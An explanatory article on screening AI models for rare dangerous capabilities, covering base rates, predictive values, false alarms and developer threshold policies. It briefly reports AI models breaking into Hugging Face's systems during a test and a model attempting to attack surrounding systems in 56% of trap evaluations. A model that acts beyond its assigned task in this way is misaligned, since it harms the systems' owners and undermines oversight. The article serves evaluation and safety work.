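# Base rates, predictive values and false alarms in screening AI models for rare dangerous capabilities

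## How AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities

Companies that build large AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could materially help cause severe harm, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the result is above a set level, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. As in medical screening, the tests flag some models that lack the capability and clear some that have it. How far to trust a result depends on how often each error occurs and on the base rate, which is the share of tested models that have the capability.

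### What counts as a dangerous capability

A model's skill can be impressive without being dangerous. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger therefore depends on who is using the model and for what. A model that explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person little closer to a bomb, because that person still has no centrifuges or uranium. A state with laboratories and trained staff might gain a good deal from the same explanation.

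OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to harm on that scale, including biology and cyberattack. In biology, the concern is a model that gives someone with only basic technical training more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 could. In cyberattack, it is a model that finds previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turns them into working attacks without human guidance.

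The remaining area is automated AI research, where the harm is less direct. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could arrive faster than its oversight can handle. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace, which would mean two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate happening in one year.

### The kinds of test

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help to kill thousands of people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that safety evaluations measure proxies for the real risk. Proxies that more closely resemble the harm tend to cost more to measure.

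Benchmarks take the fewest resources to run. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and a computer can usually do the marking. One example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, estimates that developers can compare a new model with older ones on such benchmarks within days. A high score shows that the model can produce the information, but not whether a web search would find the same information or whether anyone could act on it.

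In an agent task, the model gets tools and a job to finish. The standard agent task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. For AI research, the evaluation group METR built RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems scored against the work of human experts. These tasks come closer to the harm because the model has to carry out the work rather than describe it.

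These tests are still hard to interpret. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can find a planted software flaw. The model may recite the solution if the flaw was in its training data, or look it up if it has internet access. Cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking it up, but then the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online.

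In expert red-teaming for dangerous capabilities, specialists try to draw out the most dangerous performance they can from a model. The term "red-teaming" also often means trying to break a model's safeguards. In capability testing, the specialists may concentrate on a bottleneck, a step that stops most would-be attackers, such as the hands-on laboratory skill that biology novices lack. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that assessing bottlenecks takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first findings call for more work.

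Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, are the tests closest to the harm. CSIS reports two results from biology. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. These results are compatible because the first study tested written plans and the second tested laboratory work, but a developer relying on the first might flag a model that a developer relying on the second would clear. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

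Trials of this kind cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk. The trials also differ from a real attack because the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which an attacker would have to find alone.

The results of every kind of test also depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a biology test by refusing questions it could answer, so developers often test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users keep finding better elicitation methods after release.

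### From a result to a safeguard

Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, have published policies that tie safeguards to test results. The developer sets a capability threshold, the level of real ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, and tests each new model for signs that it has reached that level. If it has, the safeguards must be in place before the developer proceeds with the model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied until February 2026 allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were ready.

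The capability threshold describes what a model can do in the world. A test yields only a score, so the developer also needs a cutoff, and it flags any model that scores at or above it. OpenAI calls its cutoffs "indicative thresholds" and fixes them in advance. The cutoff is a proxy for the capability threshold, and a cautious developer can lower the cutoff to leave a margin.

When a model's score crosses a cutoff, people still have to judge what the result means. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Anthropic also relies heavily on judgement. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

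One safeguard is a misuse classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Another is tighter security around the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's protections. A developer can also restrict release so that only vetted users have access to the most hazardous abilities.

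OpenAI followed this sequence with its model Astra. The company requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also requires safeguards during development if the model reaches "Critical". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It immediately tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules.

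OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

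On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the stored model and constant monitoring among the new protections. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also hinder legitimate defensive work. OpenAI began the safeguards when it could not rule out the capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had it. Below, "flag" means any test result that calls for extra safeguards or further testing, and it can fall well short of proof.

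These policies are still changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The policies are also no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI (2026) has published a companion document explaining how its practices correspond to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

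### Screening and diagnosis

In medicine, screening means giving a cheap test to many people to find the few who need a closer examination, called diagnosis. A mammogram screens for breast cancer, and a biopsy of the suspicious tissue shows whether cancer is present.

AI developers divide testing in a similar way. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model its framework covers and keeps "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, for cases where its advisory group wants more evidence. Developers often apply a coarser filter first. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the models are specialised in something like biological sequences. Developers typically also skip the full assessment for models they expect to stay well below the leading ones on general benchmarks. In doubtful cases,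 they may prefer to test too many models because they consider a missed capability worse than an unnecessary test.

Screening for dangerous capabilities tests the model itself. Companies also screen how people use a model after release, and the two are easy to confuse because both can start with a test that uses few resources. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic outlined a system in which a small model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. A false alarm in that kind of screening interrupts one person's work, while a false alarm about a model can delay or restrict it for everybody.

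The definition of "the model" also has to include its set-up. OpenAI counts a significant change in how it offers an existing model as a reason to assess it again. Such changes include letting users train the model further and releasing its weights.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose that developers screen 100 models for one dangerous capability, and that 10 of them truly have it. The numbers are invented.

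| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 9 (false alarms) | 17 |
| **Cleared** | 2 (misses) | 81 | 83 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false alarm occurs when the test flags a model without the capability, and a miss occurs when it clears a model that has it. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the test flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of models without the capability that the test clears, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same two figures in its mammography example, so the invented test is about as good as a familiar medical one.

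Each measure uses only one column of the table, so the base rate does not affect it. If 50 of the 100 models had the capability instead of 10, the same test would flag 40 of those 50, and its sensitivity would still be 80%. The false alarm rate, which is 100% minus the specificity, also uses only one column. The test flags 9 of the 90 models without the capability, so the rate is 10%. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 9 out of 17 in this table and changes with the base rate.

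Using the table requires knowing which column each model belongs in. For real models there is seldom an agreed way to find this out, and the wording of the thresholds makes it harder. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's High threshold for biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. A model that enabled 0.1% of novices to do so would belong in the left or right column depending on how the threshold is read.

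### Two meanings of "rare"

A dangerous capability can be rare in that few models have it. This is low prevalence, also called a low base rate, and in the table the prevalence is 10%. People also call a capability rare when a particular model shows it on only a few attempts, which is a low success rate for that model.

The share of models that have a capability can differ greatly from the rate at which a single model succeeds. For example, one model in a hundred might be able to break into a hardened server and succeed on every attempt, or all hundred might be able to but each succeed on only one attempt in fifty. Many published percentages are rates for a single model. When OpenAI set traps to see whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.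 These figures measure what each model tends to do, not what it can do or how many models share the tendency, so using 56% as the prevalence in a base-rate calculation would give a meaningless result.

A low success rate does not show that a model lacks a capability. If a model produces a working attack on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 200 give a chance of about 98%. An attacker can often make that many attempts at a software attack with little time or money. Laboratory work in biology is usually harder to repeat that often, because each attempt takes time and materials. The same 2% success rate could therefore cross a sensible threshold in cybersecurity but not in biology.

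## What a flag or a clear result means at a given base rate

Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct result for models with and without the capability, respectively. A developer that has a test result wants to know whether the model has the capability, so it needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged model has the capability, and the negative predictive value is the probability that a cleared model lacks it. In the table of 100 invented models above, 8 of the 17 flagged models had the capability, so the positive predictive value was 47%. Of the 83 cleared models, 81 lacked it, so the negative predictive value was 98%.

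Each predictive value is calculated from one row of that table, and each row includes both models that have the capability and models that lack it. The proportions in a row depend on how many of each kind were screened, so the predictive values change with prevalence even if the test stays the same.

### One test at three prevalences

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and developers run it on 1,000 models, of which 10 have the capability. The test flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99 models. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models (8.3%) have the capability, while 891 of the 892 cleared models (99.9%) lack it.

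The same test gives very different predictive values if the capability is more common:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Correct clear results | A flag is right | A clear result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 9 | 99 | 1 | 891 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| **10%** | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| **50%** | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |

At 1% prevalence, 990 of every 1,000 models lack the capability and only 10 have it, so nearly all the test's errors are false alarms. The predictive values equal the 90% that a developer might quote as the test's accuracy only when prevalence is 50%.

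A developer usually judges one new model at a time, not a thousand. The arithmetic still applies if prevalence is taken to mean the probability, before the test, that this model has the capability. That probability is hard to estimate for real models, and it depends on which other models the developer compares the new one with.

### From counts to Bayes' rule

The same count works for any prevalence, written p. Out of all the models tested, the share that have the capability and get a flag is p × sensitivity. The share that lack it and get a flag anyway is (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Every flag belongs to one of these two groups, so dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

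positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The same reasoning applied to the cleared models gives

negative predictive value = [(1 − p) × specificity] / [(1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)]

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a result given a condition into the probability of the condition given the result. At 1% prevalence, the formula for a flag gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), which is again 8.3%.

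The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Among flagged models, the odds of having the capability are the correct flags divided by the false alarms, or (p × sensitivity) / [(1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]. That fraction splits into two factors:

odds after a flag = [p / (1 − p)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

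The left factor is the prior odds, or the odds before the test. The right factor is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. For the 90/90 test, this ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The likelihood ratio of a clear result is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which for the same test is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth.

A reader can reproduce the whole table from these two numbers. At 1% prevalence, a flag multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by 9, giving 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of one in twelve. At 10% prevalence, a flag turns odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 9, an even chance. A clear result divides the odds by 9, so at 1% prevalence, 1 to 99 becomes 1 to 891.

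The odds form separates what the developer believed before the test from what the test adds. Two people who disagree about how likely a new model is to be dangerous can still agree that a flag should multiply their odds by 9.

Likelihood ratios also let a developer use the score itself, not just the flag. Suppose that 60% of models with the capability score far above the cutoff and another 30% score slightly above it, while the figures for models without the capability are 1% and 9%. The test still has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but a score far above the cutoff has a likelihood ratio of 60, and a score slightly above it has a ratio of only 3.3. At 1% prevalence, the probability of the capability is about 38% for a model that scores far above the cutoff and about 3% for one that scores slightly above it, a difference that is lost if the developer records only the flag.

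### Why specificity decides what a flag is worth

When a capability is rare, making the test more sensitive only slightly increases the chance that a flag is correct. At 1% prevalence, a test that caught all 10 capable models in 1,000 instead of 9 would still raise 99 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 99 to about 10, and nearly half of the flags would be correct. At 99.9% specificity, about 90% of the flags would be correct.

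The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, explains the difference. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so perfecting it raises this test's ratio only from 9 to 10, while each halving of the false alarm rate doubles the ratio. As a rough guide, a flag from a sensitive test is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false alarm rate is lower than the prevalence.

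Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be real for software that watches computer logs for signs of a break-in. His example was a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

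Axelsson's operator has to handle alarms from a million records a day, whereas an AI developer tests far fewer models. A developer that tests ten models a year with a 10% false alarm rate would expect about one false alarm a year and could investigate every flag. Testing so few models keeps the number of false alarms manageable, but it does not make any single flag more likely to be correct.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that intrusion detection researchers use "false alarm rate" for both the share of harmless cases that are flagged and the share of flags that are wrong. For the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at 1% prevalence, the first is 10% and the second is about 92%.

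Erbacher also warns that research data sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, and cites one in which attacks make up 40% of the test data. At that prevalence, the 90/90 test has a positive predictive value of 86%. Anyone who applied that figure at 1% prevalence would overstate the predictive value of a flag tenfold.

### Why a clear result is nearly always right

At 1% prevalence, a negative predictive value of 99.9% does not prove that a test is excellent, because a developer that cleared every model without testing any would be right 99% of the time. A test that missed half of the capable models, with specificity still at 90%, would give clear results that were right 99.4% of the time. Axelsson found the same pattern in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm is almost always correct regardless of how many intrusions the software catches.

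A better measure is how far a clear result lowers the probability that the model has the capability. The 90/90 test lowers it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 892, while the test that misses half of the capable models lowers it only to about 1 in 179. Both tests have a negative predictive value above 99%, but a model cleared by the weaker test is about five times as likely to have the capability.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows how misleading such percentages can be. A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The council, a body of scientists that advises the government, reviewed its use for finding spies among employees of the Department of Energy's laboratories. It calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs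 supports:

| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set to catch most spies** | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| **Set to limit false alarms** | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the cutoff set to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail, and about 1 in 200 of them is a spy. With the cutoff set so that only 41 people fail, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. An employee who passes then has a 99.92% chance of being loyal, compared with 99.90% for an employee picked at random, so a pass is almost no evidence of loyalty.

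The National Research Council then applied the cutoff that catches 80% of liars to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. This time 4,800 people fail, and 4,000 of them, or 83%, are guilty. In both groups the test flags 80% of the guilty and about 16% of the innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 5. The results differ only because the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1 for a suspect and 1 to 999 for an employee. In a wider set of calculations, the National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct flag far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of cutoff does.

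The percentage of correct results is therefore a poor way to judge a test for something rare. Meehl and Rosen described this problem in clinical psychology in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They considered a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than using the base rates alone. They wrote that they could seldom apply this standard to published tests, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported".

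The 90/90 test fails Meehl and Rosen's standard at 1% prevalence. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 models correctly, while clearing every model untested would classify 990 correctly. At 10% prevalence both methods classify 900 correctly, and at 50% the test classifies 900 correctly and clearing every model only 500. The standard is a useful check on accuracy claims that omit the base rate. For dangerous capabilities, however, counting correct decisions is not enough, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Clearing every model gives more correct decisions at 1% prevalence but misses every dangerous model. A developer that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm could reasonably prefer the test.

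### The base-rate fallacy and its converse

The base-rate fallacy is judging what a test result means from the test's accuracy without considering how common the condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease, although most people guess that the patient is probably ill.

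The same mistake is easy to make when an AI model does the detecting. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, imagines a language model with a 1% error rate searching the day's news for an event that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. About ten of every eleven reports that the event happened would be false, though the 1% error rate makes it tempting to be 99% confident in each one.

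The fallacy comes partly from confusing two probabilities that sound alike. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues treated a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive value. In AI testing, the same mistake would be to infer from "90% of dangerous models fail this test" that "a model that fails this test is 90% likely to be dangerous".

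Many later experiments found that people neglect base rates. Others found that people make some use of them, but only when the experimenter supplied the figures, and then even irrelevant base rates swayed their judgements. This is a concern for AI evaluations, whose results rarely come with a base rate.

People who have learned about the fallacy can make the converse mistake of dismissing a flag because most flags are false. At 1% prevalence, eleven of every twelve flags from the 90/90 test are false alarms, but a flagged model is still more than eight times as likely to have the capability as it was before the test, and about 74 times as likely as a model that the test cleared. An 8.3% probability that a model could help someone cause mass deaths is too high to ignore.

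Psychologists have argued over a version of this mistake in hiring. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris object that critics reject valid tests for having high false-positive rates, typically when base rates are low. They grant that the argument has merit in some situations, but consider it generally inappropriate in personnel selection. Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel criticised their position, and Martin and Terris rejected all of their criticisms.

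Martin and Terris do have a natural defence in hiring, because an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn many people away anyway, and even a weak test can improve the choice. An AI developer has no such quota and could release every model it builds, so a flag has to be informative enough to justify any delay or restriction that follows.

A developer can have good reason to respond to a flag even if it is probably wrong. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It added that if agencies used them anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, and no one should lose a job because of the test alone. Similarly, a flag with a predictive value of 8.3% is weak grounds for cancelling a model but may be ample grounds for examining it more closely. How strong the grounds must be depends on how much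 harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

People can also make the opposite mistake and get into the habit of dismissing flags. Drawing on studies of industrial control rooms, Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. At 10% prevalence, half of the 90/90 test's flags are false, but a flag still raises the probability that a model has the capability from 10% to 50%.

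### Whether a test's error rates stay fixed

All the calculations for the 90/90 test assume that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% at any prevalence, but medical researchers object that the two figures often change with prevalence. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes the assumption to Ledley and Lusted, who held that the figures depend on the nature of the disease and not on the population tested. It gives two reasons why they were wrong: most tests divide a continuous trait into "positive" and "negative", and the disease can be more severe in one population than in another.

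Both reasons apply to AI models. Ability comes in degrees, and the capability threshold is one point on that scale. A test is more likely to wrongly flag a model just below the threshold than one far below it, and more likely to miss a model just above the threshold than one far above it. The error rates therefore depend on how many of the tested models are close to the threshold.

Suppose that developers give one test to two groups of 1,000 models. The mixed group consists largely of weak models, and the leading group contains the strongest models available. The numbers are invented:

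| Model's true ability | Chance of a flag | Models in the mixed group | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Far below the threshold** | 2% | 900 | 250 |
| **Just below** | 30% | 90 | 250 |
| **Just above** | 70% | 10 | 250 |
| **Far above** | 98% | 0 | 250 |

In the leading group, 500 of the 1,000 models have the capability. The test flags 420 of them and 80 of the others, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. In the mixed group, only 10 of the 1,000 models have the capability. The test flags 7 of them and 45 of the others, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is about 95%. The test is equally likely to flag a model of a given ability in either group, so these rates differ only because the mix of abilities does.

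This matches the usual pattern in medicine. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

Despite the objection, Bayes' rule gives the right answer for each group as long as the error rates come from that group. Error rates measured on one group can mislead a developer who applies them to another. With the leading group's figures, the developer would expect 5% of the flags in the mixed group to be right. The true figure is 7 out of 52, or 13%. The developer would also underestimate the share of cleared models that have the capability, expecting 0.19% when the true figure is 0.32%.

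Even so, how often a flag is right still depends strongly on the base rate. It is right 84% of the time in the leading group and 13% of the time in the mixed group. In simple models of tests that divide a continuous trait, Brenner and Gefeller (1997) also found that predictive values varied strongly with prevalence, though usually less than they would have if sensitivity and specificity had stayed fixed. They found that likelihood ratios varied even more than sensitivity and specificity did. In the invented example, the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 5 in the leading group and about 15 in the mixed group, so a developer cannot treat it as a fixed property of the test.

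AI developers are more tempted to make the opposite error and overestimate specificity. Old, weak models are convenient for measuring it because they are the ones developers can most confidently say lack a dangerous capability. In the invented example, a developer that measured specificity only on models far below the threshold would get 98% and expect 10 false alarms among the 500 leading models that lack the capability, but there would be 80.

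## How common a dangerous capability is, and among which models

In the last example, the same capability had a prevalence of 1% in the mixed group and 50% in the leading group. Prevalence is a share of some group, so anyone who quotes a figure has to choose the group first, which statisticians call the reference class. For AI models, the reference class could be all published models, those trained with more than a set amount of computation, the newest models from the leading companies, or one developer's successive versions.

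### One set of results, several base rates

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It covers nine models that tried to break into The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

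Those 3 attempts in 10 are a success rate for one model. To get a prevalence, suppose that a model has the capability if it finished at least once. The answer then depends on which of the nine models go into the count:

| Group | Models tested | Models that finished | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All nine** | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| **Released in 2026** | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| **Made by Anthropic** | 5 | 1 | 20% |
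| **Made by OpenAI** | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Among all published models the share would be far below 11%, because most of them are much weaker than these nine.

Every figure in the table is correct, but some of them are poor guides to the next model. OpenAI's figure was 0%, but its next release, GPT-5.5, became the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's figure was 20%, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Older models pulled both averages down, although each new model had more in common with its immediate predecessor.

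A narrower group resembles the new model more closely but contains fewer cases. Even with all nine models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the prevalence would run from 0.3% to 48%, assuming the models were independent draws from a large population.

The right group of models for measuring prevalence also depends on who is asking. A regulator estimating how many false alarms to expect in a year needs the prevalence among all the models it will test that year, while a developer with one flagged model needs the prevalence among models like that one.

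### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Many rules use the amount of computation in training to narrow the group of models before any capability test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. They recommend it only as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, because regulators can measure it easily and early. They recommend basing the decision to add safeguards mainly on capability thresholds.

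A filter of this kind raises prevalence among the models that remain, provided that capable models are more likely than others to pass it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, a prevalence of 2%. A compute threshold keeps 100 models, including 18 of the 20. Prevalence is now 18% among the models kept and 0.2% among the 900 dropped. With the 90/90 test from the previous section, a flag would be right 16% of the time if developers tested all 1,000 models, and 66% of the time if they tested only the 100. (This assumes that the error rates stay the same. They may well get worse, because the filter keeps the models closest to the capability threshold.)

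Nobody tests the two capable models that the filter dropped. A compute filter misses fewer capable models when capability follows compute closely. That link has been fairly strong for general-purpose chatbots. For specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls the link an open question and warns that compute thresholds may fail to identify the high-risk tools. Researchers can build many of these tools with modest computing resources, so a filter designed for chatbots could drop most of the high-risk ones.

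### A survey of biological tools

One of the few surveys with a stated denominator also covers biological tools. The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched for AI tools in eight categories, including viral vector design and vaccine modelling. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that they found 1,131 tools and scored 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of the 57 "Red", the most serious level, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

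Of the 57 scored tools, 13 (23%) were Red. That figure is not a reliable base rate for biological tools in general, because the researchers picked advanced tools that covered a range of tasks, designs and potential misuses, rather than a random sample. For the full list of 1,131 tools, the survey supports only a minimum of 13 Red tools, or 1.1%. The true share could be much higher, since nobody scored the other 1,074.

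A second difficulty is that the score combines a tool's capability with its maturity and availability, so a tool might rate higher than an equally capable one because it is easier to obtain. More than 60% of the top-rated tools are open source. The Red rating is closer to a flag than to a finding that the tool has passed a capability threshold, and the survey recommends testing the priority tools in more depth.

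### How fast prevalence changes

For general-purpose models, the nearest thing to a survey is the developers' own published ratings. These are some of the main ones for biology and cyberattack in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Model | Area | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons | Extra safeguards, without certainty that the model had reached the threshold |
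| **June 2026** | Claude Mythos 5 | Biological and chemical weapons | Above the threshold for known weapons, below the one for novel weapons |
| **By August 2026** | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattack | High, not Critical |
| **September 2026** | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | Critical |
| **November 2026** | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyberattack | Critical |

By OpenAI's own ratings, the prevalence of Critical cyber capability among its models was zero until September.

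The table cannot be used to estimate prevalence across the industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds differently and the table leaves out most of the models that developers tested and cleared. It also mixes firm findings with precautionary classifications, such as the one for Claude Opus 4. It does show the order of events. By the autumn, OpenAI's flagship had reached a level of cyberattack capability that none of the company's models had reached in the summer.

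AISI's ranges allow a check on this from outside the companies. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of the runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder reported that it had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

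The result is a limited measure of real attacks because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. It is also a poor basis for estimating prevalence. Two of the three models succeeded (67%), but all three came from OpenAI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published a week later, reports that neither Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest range. Including those two lowers the share to two of five (40%). Even so, models improved quickly. In April, one model in nine could take over a small, weakly defended network, and it failed in more than half of its attempts. By December, two models could reliably take over a hardened network.

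Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared them with closed models for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on Epoch's index of cyber ability:

| Model | Weights | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
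| **GLM-5.3** | Open | Best open model in October 2026 | 160 |
| **GPT-5.5** | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Closed | September 2026 | 171 |

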